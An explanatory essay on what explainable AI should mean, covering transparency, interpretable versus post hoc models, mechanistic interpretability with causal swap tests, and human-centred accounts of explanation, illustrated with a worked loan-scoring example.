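# What explainable AI should mean: explanation, transparency and the role of semantic reasoning

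## What is being explained, and the words for it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research aimed at making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Interest in the problem goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reasoned with hand-written rules. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began funding a systematic study of it. In the same year, the European Union adopted its data protection law, the GDPR, which many people read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

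Ten years on, researchers still do not agree on what an explanation is. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what explainability was supposed to achieve. They used a language model to read the papers and checked only 25 of its answers by hand, agreeing with 88% of them. The percentages are therefore rough, but the error rate would have to be much higher to close the gap between them.

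### A model and a refusal

A model is a function that takes an input and returns an output, such as a label, a score or a text. People can write one by hand. In machine learning, a program instead searches a large set of examples for relationships that predict some outcome, and the resulting function is the learned model. A lender's examples would be past loans, each recording the borrower's details and whether they repaid.

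Suppose a bank uses this model:

score = income − 2 × debt − 10 (the last term only if the applicant has missed a payment)

Income ranges from 0 to 100 and debt from 0 to 50, both in thousands of pounds. The bank grants the loan at a score of 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 8 and one missed payment scores 30 − 16 − 10 = 4, so the bank refuses the loan.

Some real credit scores are fairly close to this. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the company cites interpretability as a reason for this choice. The models' inputs include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

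A refusal like this one raises a why-question because the output comes without reasons and the applicant has something to lose, even if it is small. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Automated credit assessment* (2025) entitles the customer to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data went into the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, the ruling means that a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure is not enough either. The judges suggested showing the customer how different data would have changed the result. So in European law, a complete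 and correct description of a model can still fail as an explanation.

### Four questions behind one "why"

Someone who asks why the bank refused may want to know any of at least four things: how the model works for any applicant, why this applicant got this output, why the model counts debt double and sets the threshold at 20, or whether it is right to turn people down on such a basis. In Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that many debates about algorithms in credit, housing and education are frustrating because the people who demand an explanation mean different things by it.

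*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) distinguishes explaining how a model works in general from explaining how it behaved in one case. It also points out that the people who build a system want to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, while the people it affects want to know whether they were treated fairly and what to do differently next time. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying explanation methods, lists other things a person may want from an explanation: a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a global pattern.

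Explaining why a model is built as it is requires looking outside the model, at its training data and its developers' choices. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that influenced the classification shows engineers what the system used. To work out where else it will make the same mistake, they need to know how training led to a model that uses those pixels. Sheh and Monteath find that the literature largely neglects this kind of explanation.

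Another question, often the main one for lawyers, is whether a decision is justified. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that explanations matter in law mostly because they let someone check the basis of a decision against norms such as the ban on discrimination. A description of the rules helps with that only if readers can tell whether the rules are sensible, and they usually rely on intuition to do so. Intuition works for rules that are plainly good or bad, but it helps little with rules that are merely strange, and machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed.

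A medical case that Lipton retells shows how much the answers can differ. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. That is an accurate description of how the model worked, and it matched the records, in which patients with asthma died less often. The reason for the rule was the hospital's practice of treating these patients more aggressively. Using the model to decide who could wait would have been indefensible, because the hospital would have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients' death rate low.

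Writers use the word "justification" in different senses. Sheh and Monteath apply it to any explanation of a specific decision. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, record a different usage, in which justifying a prediction means saying why people should believe it is correct, whether or not the model used those reasons to reach it.

### Transparent, opaque, interpretable, comprehensible

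Sokol and Flach list seventeen common terms, from "explicability" to "sensemaking", that authors often use interchangeably. They also found circular definitions, such as calling something explainable when people can interpret it. Specialists confuse the terms too. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, set out Lipton's scheme with "explainability" as the master term, and later added footnotes saying that Lipton's master term is "interpretability" and that they had mixed the two up.

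A model is transparent if a person can inspect its workings and follow them. It is opaque if the user cannot see the path from input to output, as with a trade secret, or can see it but cannot follow it, as with a network of a billion parameters. An explanation is an account offered to show why a model gave a certain output, though there is disagreement about what else it must be. It is post hoc if a separate procedure produces it after the fact. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what caused the output, and researchers measure it with several tests that sometimes give different results.

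Most later authors start from Lipton's scheme. It divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from the model. Transparency comes in three kinds.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the vagueness matters little. For a decision tree, a chart of nested yes-or-no tests, one could measure either the size of the whole tree or the length of the path a given input takes, which can be short even in an enormous tree. By this definition, no family of models is inherently transparent. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, can be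 harder to follow than a compact neural network.

In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs don't meet this requirement. Lipton also warns that a model's weights may only look intuitive, because they depend on which other inputs are included. The association between vaccination and flu risk, for instance, can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

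Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network would work on a new problem. He also remarks that humans are not transparent in any of these senses.

The meanings of these labels have since changed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three kinds, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not support this, because a person can add two anonymous inputs by hand without knowing what either one represents. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton but uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical steps from input to output can be examined. This usage leaves out the learning procedure,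 the only part of Lipton's scheme that bears on why a model is built as it is.

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, counted words related to explanation in conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016. They covered four fields: neural networks and machine learning (the NIPS conference, now NeurIPS), language processing (ACL), computer vision (ICCV and ECCV) and cognitive science (COGSCI). They searched for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh", and adjusted the frequencies so that years and conferences could be compared. Cognitive scientists used these words far more often than researchers in the other fields. We can conclude little from this alone, because cognitive scientists study how to explain the mind, and a search for "explain" also counts authors who are only saying that they will explain a method in the next section.

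The words near explanation terms are more informative. Within twenty words of such a term, the cognitive scientists wrote about participants, tasks and effects. The language researchers wrote about features and examples, and the NIPS authors about methods, algorithms and results. Doran and colleagues concluded that some researchers want to know how a system works, while others want to know how a particular input led to its output.

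From this they drew three classes of system. An opaque system is an oracle that makes predictions without showing the user how or why, either because the owner keeps the workings secret or because inspecting them gives no insight. With an interpretable system, users can see, study and understand how the mathematics maps inputs to outputs, for instance by comparing the weights in a regression. A comprehensible system emits symbols, mostly words or pictures, along with its output, and users draw on what they already know to connect those symbols with the input and the result. Comprehensibility is a matter of degree, since some users will accept a loose connection that others reject. A network can be comprehensible even if nobody can follow its inner workings, because it may still output useful words.

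Doran and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who explains a diagnosis to a patient using a few high-level indicators from the tests, without going into how the tests work. The doctor may deliberately leave out worrying details that make no difference to the treatment. The same doctor can outline the technical reasoning from symptoms and results to diagnosis for other doctors, who can check it. Doran and colleagues think both explanations leave too much of the reasoning to the listener, and they reserve the term "truly explainable" for systems that would do that reasoning themselves.

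"Interpretable" therefore has a narrower meaning in Doran and colleagues than in Lipton, where interpretability also includes post hoc explanation. Doran and colleagues count readable models as one type of explainable AI. In Afroogh and colleagues' glossary, explainable AI is a response to models people cannot read, and a readable model does not need it. Two people could therefore agree about how a short scoring formula works but disagree about whether it is an example of explainable AI.

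### Symbols and meanings

Writers also often confuse "symbolic" with "semantic". Symbolic reasoning derives conclusions by applying explicit rules to discrete expressions, as in school algebra. Semantics is the relation between an expression, or a variable inside a model, and what it stands for in the world. Sheh and Monteath, for example, conflate the two when they require the most trustworthy kind of explanation to retain "symbolic meaning" from the underlying decision, as opposed to purely statistical information.

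A system can use symbols that mean nothing to its user. For example, a program can correctly apply the rule "if F17 is above 3 and F22 is false, assign class B", chain it with a hundred others and print every step, but a user who does not know what F17 measures will still not understand the result. Lipton's problem of anonymous inputs can therefore arise even in a system made entirely of rules. Credit models mostly avoid it because, as Selbst and Barocas note, experts choose inputs such as length of employment by hand. The comprehensible systems of Doran and colleagues have a milder form of the problem. When an image classifier prints the names of several objects, the user must supply the knowledge that such objects are often found together in a factory.

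A program can also capture some meaning without explicit symbols. The program word2vec learns from large amounts of text to represent each word as a list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions. It has no dictionary and no rules about physics. Kieser and colleagues added the points for "physics" and "stars" and found that the word that best fitted the sum was "star", followed by "astrophysics". They also found "voltage" and "electrons" closer to "electricity" than to "mechanics", as a physicist would expect. But "field" and "experiments", which belong to both subjects, were closer to "mechanics".

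So the arrangement of the points follows meaning imperfectly, and nobody can read meaning directly from the numbers. The researchers had to pick the test words and recognise good answers themselves. Distance also relates words only to other words, whereas semantics in the full sense relates words to things. It is debatable how much a network can learn about how words relate to things from how they relate to each other.

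## Explanation as showing how the model works

The most literal way to explain an output is to show the computation that produced it. On this view, asking why a model gave an output means asking what caused it, and the causes are steps inside the model. A summary that describes other steps is therefore not an explanation, however helpful people find it. Some people with this view build models that a person can read from the start. Others work out what algorithm a trained, unreadable network runs by experimenting on its internals.

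### Why a stand-in must be wrong somewhere

The best-known case for readable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, final version 2019). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, attacks the common practice of training a model too complicated to read, then training a simpler model to imitate it and offering the second as an explanation of the first.

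Rudin argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong. If the simple model matched the complicated one on every input, nobody would need the complicated one, so if there is a reason to keep both, they must differ on some inputs. If they agree on 90% of inputs, one explanation in ten is false, and the people who receive explanations cannot tell whether theirs is one of the false ones.

The loan model shows that a rule can match most of a model's decisions and still leave out a factor the model uses. Suppose the bank keeps its formula secret, and an analyst who sees only the decisions infers that the bank lends if income minus twice the debt is at least 25. The bank actually requires 20 from people with a clean record and 30 from people who have missed a payment. The analyst's simpler rule is therefore wrong only for clean applicants between 20 and 25 and for the others between 25 and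 30. If incomes and debts are spread evenly over their ranges and are unrelated to each other and to missed payments, that is fewer than 4% of applicants. The rule also predicts correctly that the bank will turn down the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8. But it doesn't show that the missed payment counted 10 points against the applicant, because it leaves out missed payments.

Rudin illustrates right outputs with wrong reasons using COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS. Race made a difference in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data and that COMPAS seems not to be linear, so a linear imitation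 could use race even if the original never does. The explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" might then fit the scores but misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Her reply doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, since a formula without race can still disadvantage one group through inputs that correlate with race.

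The argument defeats only explanations that try to copy the whole model, which is a narrower result than the words "must be wrong" suggest. A smaller claim, such as that this applicant's debt took 16 points off the score, can be exactly true without replacing the model. Rudin's separate objection to partial explanations is that they often leave out too much. She gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image a classifier relied on. For a photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photograph mattered but not what the network did with them.

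In 2026 this argument became part of a broader call for change. Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty researchers, include it in their glossary. They write that the second model is either unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown, because if it were known to be faithful, the original would count as readable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) calls for "glassbox" systems because post hoc methods only approximate a system's outputs, using a separate mechanism with no formal connection to the system.

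Afroogh and colleagues want more than readable models, though. Only one of the four parts of their programme analyses models from the inside. Another would have experts certify systems by checking their predictions, so a bank could get a model certified even if nobody understands it. The other two would give AI research firmer scientific foundations and adapt systems to particular groups of users.

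### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must predict less accurately than opaque ones, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something. This matters because many people would accept the rest of her argument and still use opaque models, expecting better predictions. Her main example is a model with three rules, which a program named CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1% of these entries are wrong, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

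CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, another rule is justified only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin's second case is a 2018 credit-scoring competition in which FICO required entrants to build an opaque model to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her co-workers entered a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the readable and opaque models performed equally well on that data. In her earlier project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let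 the team find and correct errors in the data.

She explains these results by arguing that a finite dataset usually allows many models that are about equally accurate but work differently. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. This is a reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given problem.

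Newer results support Rudin in part. Many of the best readable models for tables are additive:

prediction = constant + f₁(first input) + f₂(second input) + …

The loan formula has this form, with f₁ equal to income and f₂ equal to minus twice the debt. An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) learns each f from data as a curve that a person can plot. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, perform best when the output is a number. The comparison includes no opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable one. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

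The performance lost by using an interpretable model varies widely between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three opaque methods with three that it classes as fully interpretable, on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1. Its own method is a neural network with a component added to split its activity into separate features. On six datasets this network came within 0.02 of the best opaque model or slightly beat it, and on the seventh it trailed by 0.06. Logistic regression, which is much easier to read, did well on some datasets but scored 0.22 on one where the best opaque model reached 0.64.

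Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. The newest kind is a network trained once on huge numbers of artificial tables, which can then make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its network ranked eleventh on TabArena, a benchmark with 51 datasets and 99 methods, with a rating of 1,676. A standard random forest (an average of many decision trees) is set at 1,000. The rating is an Elo score, which reflects how often a method beats the others but gives little information about how large its wins are, so a method could lead the ranking by a margin too small to matter to a bank.

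Making a readable model more accurate can also make it harder to read. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compares models that predict bicycle hire. The typical error was 142 for a linear model, 100 for an EBM with one curve per input, and 49 for an EBM with added terms for pairs of inputs. But each pair needs a contour map, and Koike finds these maps too irregular for people to interpret or check against their knowledge of the subject. His alternative allows each pair only one smooth hill or valley. With fifteen of these, the error was 66.

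For passengers on the Titanic, Koike shows a version with three such terms, one of which raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class. For one passenger, who died, the constant and the three terms add up to about −1.92, which converts to a 13% chance of survival. The sum is easy to follow. But on a set of 70,000 health records, adding curves and pairs to a linear model hardly helped. Plain logistic regression scored 0.825 at telling people with diabetes from people without, and the best model with pairs scored 0.832.

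So Rudin was right that a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, but on some tabular datasets it is. Her two policy proposals allow for this. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Either rule would make a bank find out how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model before choosing an opaque one.

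### Readable models of images and text

Readable models are harder to build for images and text, because a single pixel means nothing and a short list of rules over pixels would not help anyone. Rudin argues that each field has to define readability for itself. For images, she and her colleagues built a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and other parts resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The network adds up these similarity scores to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the computation. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on.

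*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that is readable by design. The company Guide Labs presented it in August 2026, a month after Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote that large language models had no known form of this kind. Just before the output, an added module rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of concepts that people can name, drawn from a library of over 33,000, plus a remainder for whatever the library misses. The score of each possible next word is then exactly the sum of what the concepts and the remainder contribute.

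The module makes up 4% of the model. Guide Labs compared versions trained with very different amounts of computing power and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average on standard tests is within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is strong evidence against the idea that a language model has to be completely opaque to be useful. The module does not make the whole model readable in Rudin's sense. The user can see that a concept raised the score of a word, but an ordinary network with billions of parameters computed whether the concept applied, and its steps are as hard to follow as before.

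### Opening a finished network

To follow those steps, researchers have to study the network itself. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find out what computation a trained network carries out. They can often examine the whole network, since many developers publish all of their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs.

Publishing the weights gives people access to the computation without explaining it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that anyone who has the weights knows every cause of the output at the lowest level. For any input, a computer can print every multiplication and addition that leads to the output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that this printout is a formal proof that the network gives that output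 for that input. The printout is useless to a reader, though, because it is enormous and identifies no pattern that applies to other inputs.

An explanation therefore has to leave out some detail. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) adopts a formula from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, in which the best explanation minimises a weighted sum of its size and its departure from the original model. Rudin's formula for choosing rules has the same form, but it counts mistakes about the world instead of mistakes about the model. The right weighting depends on the purpose, since someone debugging a model needs more detail than someone deciding whether to rely on one prediction.

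A short description can also be entirely made up, so researchers need a way to check it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm is a true simplification of a complicated network. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

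*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first adds a and b, stores the result in one hidden unit, and then adds c. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), the unit should hold 4 + 5 = 9. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrites the unit with its value from the (4, 5, 6) run and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12. If the unit plays no part in the sum, the output will stay at 6.

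A single output of 12 is weak evidence that the unit holds a + b, because a unit that held b + c would also produce 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Taking the unit's value from a run on (4, 6, 9) separates the two hypotheses, because the output should be 13 if the unit holds a + b and 16 if it holds b + c. To establish the hypothesis, the researcher has to get the predicted result for every pair of inputs, and with single digits there are a million pairs. In practice, researchers often report the share of tested pairs that give the predicted result, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

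The swap test is stricter than probing, an older technique in which researchers train a small model to read some quantity from the hidden units. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. To pass the swap test, the unit has to affect the output in the way the hypothesis predicts.

Geiger and Lu's team also tried the method on a harder task. They trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences full of words like "every" and "not every". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and a simpler one got 46%. Using the swaps, the researchers found that the BERT network partly followed the logical structure they had used to label the sentences. They found no such structure in the simpler network. This gives some idea of why the BERT network did better, which they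 could not have learned from the test scores alone.

Partial matches like this are common. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returns to the sum of three numbers, this time in GPT-2 small, an early language model trained to add. It considers five states the network might be in at a given layer: nothing added yet, one of the three possible pairs added, or everything added. A hypothesis based on one state may be only partly faithful to what the network does, so the paper combines several. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses swaps to argue that one of Meta's Llama language models handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

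The test has a loophole, however. Networks usually spread a quantity over many units, so researchers first translate a layer's activity into new variables, swap one of those, and translate back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In its experiments with complicated translations, untrained language models with random weights scored 100% on swaps for a task about who receives something in a sentence.

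In such cases the translation must be performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which are too simple to compute much themselves. This sensible restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes do not. A high score therefore means little unless the reader knows which translations the researcher allowed.

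Researchers can also use the swap test during training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network so that swaps inside it have the effects a chosen algorithm predicts. This combines the two approaches, because the developer picks a readable algorithm in advance and trains the network to match it.

### What philosophers add

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers as lasting partners to clarify its concepts and refine its methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do some of this work by setting four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic.

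An explanation must be about the model itself. A chatbot includes a procedure for choosing words and perhaps a search tool as well as the network, so an account of the network alone may not explain what the whole product does. The explanation must also refer to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" fails this requirement because there is no aether, even though it describes a chain of causes. The explanation must be causal and leave no gaps. To explain why a heated metal rod expanded, one has to say that its atoms vibrate more strongly and move further apart, not just that metals expand when heated. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, as the prediction of 12 is.

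They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Adding a and b first gives the same total as adding b and c first, so both accounts of the adding network are behaviourally faithful, though at most one of them may describe the steps the network takes. Explanatory faithfulness is a stricter standard than the one in Rudin's main argument, because a stand-in could agree with the original model on every input and still fail it.

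The stricter standard makes sense only if there is a fact about which steps a network takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. They argue similarly that a network that predicts new cases well must contain something like a true theory of its subject, and that there is one ideal explanation of its behaviour to discover. But Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that several algorithms can fit the same network. If that is common, a successful swap test shows that an explanation is acceptable, but not that it is the only one.

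Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the choice of explanation depends partly on the researcher, who decides how much precision is enough and brings assumptions about how networks store information. They also admit that the field rests on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, and they offer no argument for it. If networks rely on many concepts that no human could grasp, even a perfect method would produce nothing people could understand.

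### The loan refusal

This view makes a readable model simple to explain. The bank publishes its formula, and the applicant can see how income, debt and the missed payment alone produced the score of 4. If the missed payment was a clerical error, anyone can work out that the score rises to 14, still short of 20. Rudin also values being able to see what a model leaves out. A loan officer can see that this formula ignores savings and consider them separately, but judges who use COMPAS may not know that it ignores how serious the current crime is.

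The formula does not show why the bank counts debt double. Rudin accepts this limit because she uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how the model works, as opposed to how the world works.

Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a neural network that gives every applicant exactly the same score. The old explanation still predicts every decision, but it may no longer describe the steps that produce the score. One hidden unit might hold income minus twice the debt, or it might hold the total of all the deductions. To find out, an engineer could record the unit's value for a second applicant, who has an income of 60, a debt of 10 and no missed payments, and insert it while the network scores the original applicant. If the unit holds income minus twice the debt, the network subtracts the original applicant's 10-point penalty from 40 and gets 30, enough for a loan. If it holds the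 total deductions, the network subtracts 20 from the original applicant's income of 30 and gets 10, another refusal.

The applicant has little reason to care which is true, because income, debt and the missed payment affect the score in the same way in either case. The engineer may care a great deal, because two networks that give the same scores for every income up to 100 can still give different scores for an income of 300, and knowing the steps inside each network is one way to predict those scores.

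## Explanation as an answer given to a person

Other writers start from the applicant instead of the model. For them, an explanation is an answer to someone's question, and it works if that person comes to understand what they wanted to know. It may leave out the model's inner steps entirely.

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, apply this idea to linear models like the bank's. They call such a model interpretable because a reasonably skilled person can follow it. But a list of weights probably means nothing to a layperson, so they call the model explainable only when something also tells people which weights affected their own case. By this standard, a bank that publishes its formula has only made an explanation possible.

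### What people ask for

Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers took over the word "explanation" and changed its meaning. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have long studied how people explain things to each other. In explainable AI, the word usually means a simple model that approximates a complicated one. None of the papers on a reading list for the field used social science research on explanation, according to a check that Mittelstadt and colleagues cite.

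The computer scientist Tim Miller led that check. He then tried to fill the gap with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a long review of how people choose, give and judge explanations.

Miller found that people's why-questions are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science (not the Lipton who classified kinds of transparency), held that a good answer gives a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the other case.

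Suppose the applicant with a score of 4 asks why the bank turned them down but lent to someone with an income of 60, a debt of 10 and no missed payments. The answer is their lower income and their missed payment. Debt doesn't explain the difference, because the successful applicant owes more. If the applicant asks instead why they got a refusal and not a loan, debt becomes a good answer, because without it they would have scored exactly 20. The formula and the refusal are the same in both cases, but the right explanation depends on what the applicant contrasts the refusal with.

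Explanations that give each input an importance weight often hide this contrast. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask how anyone could measure the importance of a salary to a loan decision when the model can only score people who have one. The researcher has to compare it with some other salary, and it is unclear which. In the bank's formula, an income of 30 adds 30 points compared with an income of zero, but takes away 20 compared with an income of 50. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant either that their income helped or that it hurt.

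People also pick only one or two causes from an event's full causal history, and they tend to pick whatever seems abnormal. The causes of the refusal include the applicant's career, the bank's past loans and the decisions of whoever built the model. The most natural explanation would probably be the missed payment, even though a clean record alone would not have got the applicant the loan.

Miller's third finding is that causes matter more to people than probabilities. He gives the example of a student who asks why they got only 50% in an exam. Hearing that most students scored about 50% doesn't help much. Hearing why most students did badly helps more, and hearing what this student got wrong helps most.

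Finally, explanation is social. The person explaining takes account of what the listener already believes, and can keep each answer short because the listener can ask for more. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of arthropods and answers questions about its labels. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and the program replies that it counted eight legs, whereas a beetle has six. The user points out that an octopus also has eight. The program replies that it only classifies arthropods.

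These findings are about what people prefer, which is not always what informs them best. A short answer about one abnormal cause works well between people who share much background knowledge, but a regulator who suspects a bank of discrimination needs many of the details that everyday explanations leave out. Mittelstadt and colleagues partly allow for this by calling for methods that let people question a decision, argue about whether it was justified and contest it.

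### Understanding as the goal

If explanations are for people, how good they are depends on who receives them and what those people need. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, distinguish users, developers, affected people, the organisations that deploy a system, and regulators. They collected 29 aims of these groups from more than 100 publications, including finding bugs and giving informed consent. In their model, explanations achieve these aims only by improving someone's understanding, so the same information can help a developer but not a borrower who doesn't understand it.

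Most of the publications only asserted that explanations would help. The most common aim was for people to trust systems to the right degree. Langer and colleagues list dozens of papers that claimed this benefit without testing it, and eleven that did test it. Two of the eleven found the benefit, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. We therefore cannot assume that an explanation designed for people will help them.

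In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that researchers have not said what it means to understand a model or a decision, and that they cannot tell whether an explanation works until they do. Philosophers usually require an explanation to be true, which Páez thinks is impossible for many machine learning models. He thinks a theory of understanding can be less strict, because people can understand something through a simplification that is partly false. He judges a simplification by how well it suits the people using it and their purpose.

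Páez separates understanding why a model gave one output from understanding the model as a whole, as someone might understand a city or a period of history. He concludes that simplified stand-in models are the best way to understand the whole model, and that understanding a single output requires them too. Rudin takes nearly the opposite view and rejects stand-ins because they must be wrong somewhere. Páez accepts that they are wrong and asks whether they help people understand the model.

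Science offers some support for Páez. Newton's physics is false at very large and very small scales, but engineers use it every day. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the same comparison as a warning. Engineers know where Newton's physics breaks down, and they correct satellite navigation for general relativity because it would otherwise be too inaccurate. But a person who receives a simplified account of a model usually doesn't know where the account stops being accurate, so it can easily mislead them.

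The analyst's rule from the last section, that the bank lends if income minus twice the debt is at least 25, shows why both sides have a point. The rule is rarely wrong, and a journalist could learn a lot about the bank's lending from it. But an applicant who has missed a payment would wrongly conclude from it that an income of 41 is enough. If they applied again with that income, they would score 15 and be refused again.

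### People explain themselves without showing their neurons

The most direct argument for leaving the mechanism out of an explanation comes from sociology. Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, rejects the assumption that people must be able to see inside a system to explain it.

Esposito treats transparency as passive. A transparent system is built so that people with enough skill and information can see what it does, but it does nothing extra for its users. Explainability is active, because the system has to produce an account of itself for somebody. She takes both terms from the 2019 survey that nests Lipton's three kinds of transparency within one another. On these definitions, a system can produce explanations while its workings stay hidden.

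Esposito draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to show that such explanations are worth having. According to Luhmann, listeners have no access to a speaker's thoughts and build their own understanding from what the speaker says, so communication never transfers a thought from one person to another. People still communicate successfully, which means that lack of access to other people's thoughts is a normal condition of communication, not an obstacle to it.

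When a puzzled listener asks why, the speaker says something more, chosen to suit the question. Esposito, following Luhmann, calls this a reformulation. It might be a story, a convention, a rule or a technical account, depending on the setting. The listener learns nothing about the speaker's neurons and does not need to. The explanation succeeds if the listener then understands enough to respond, object or take the matter further.

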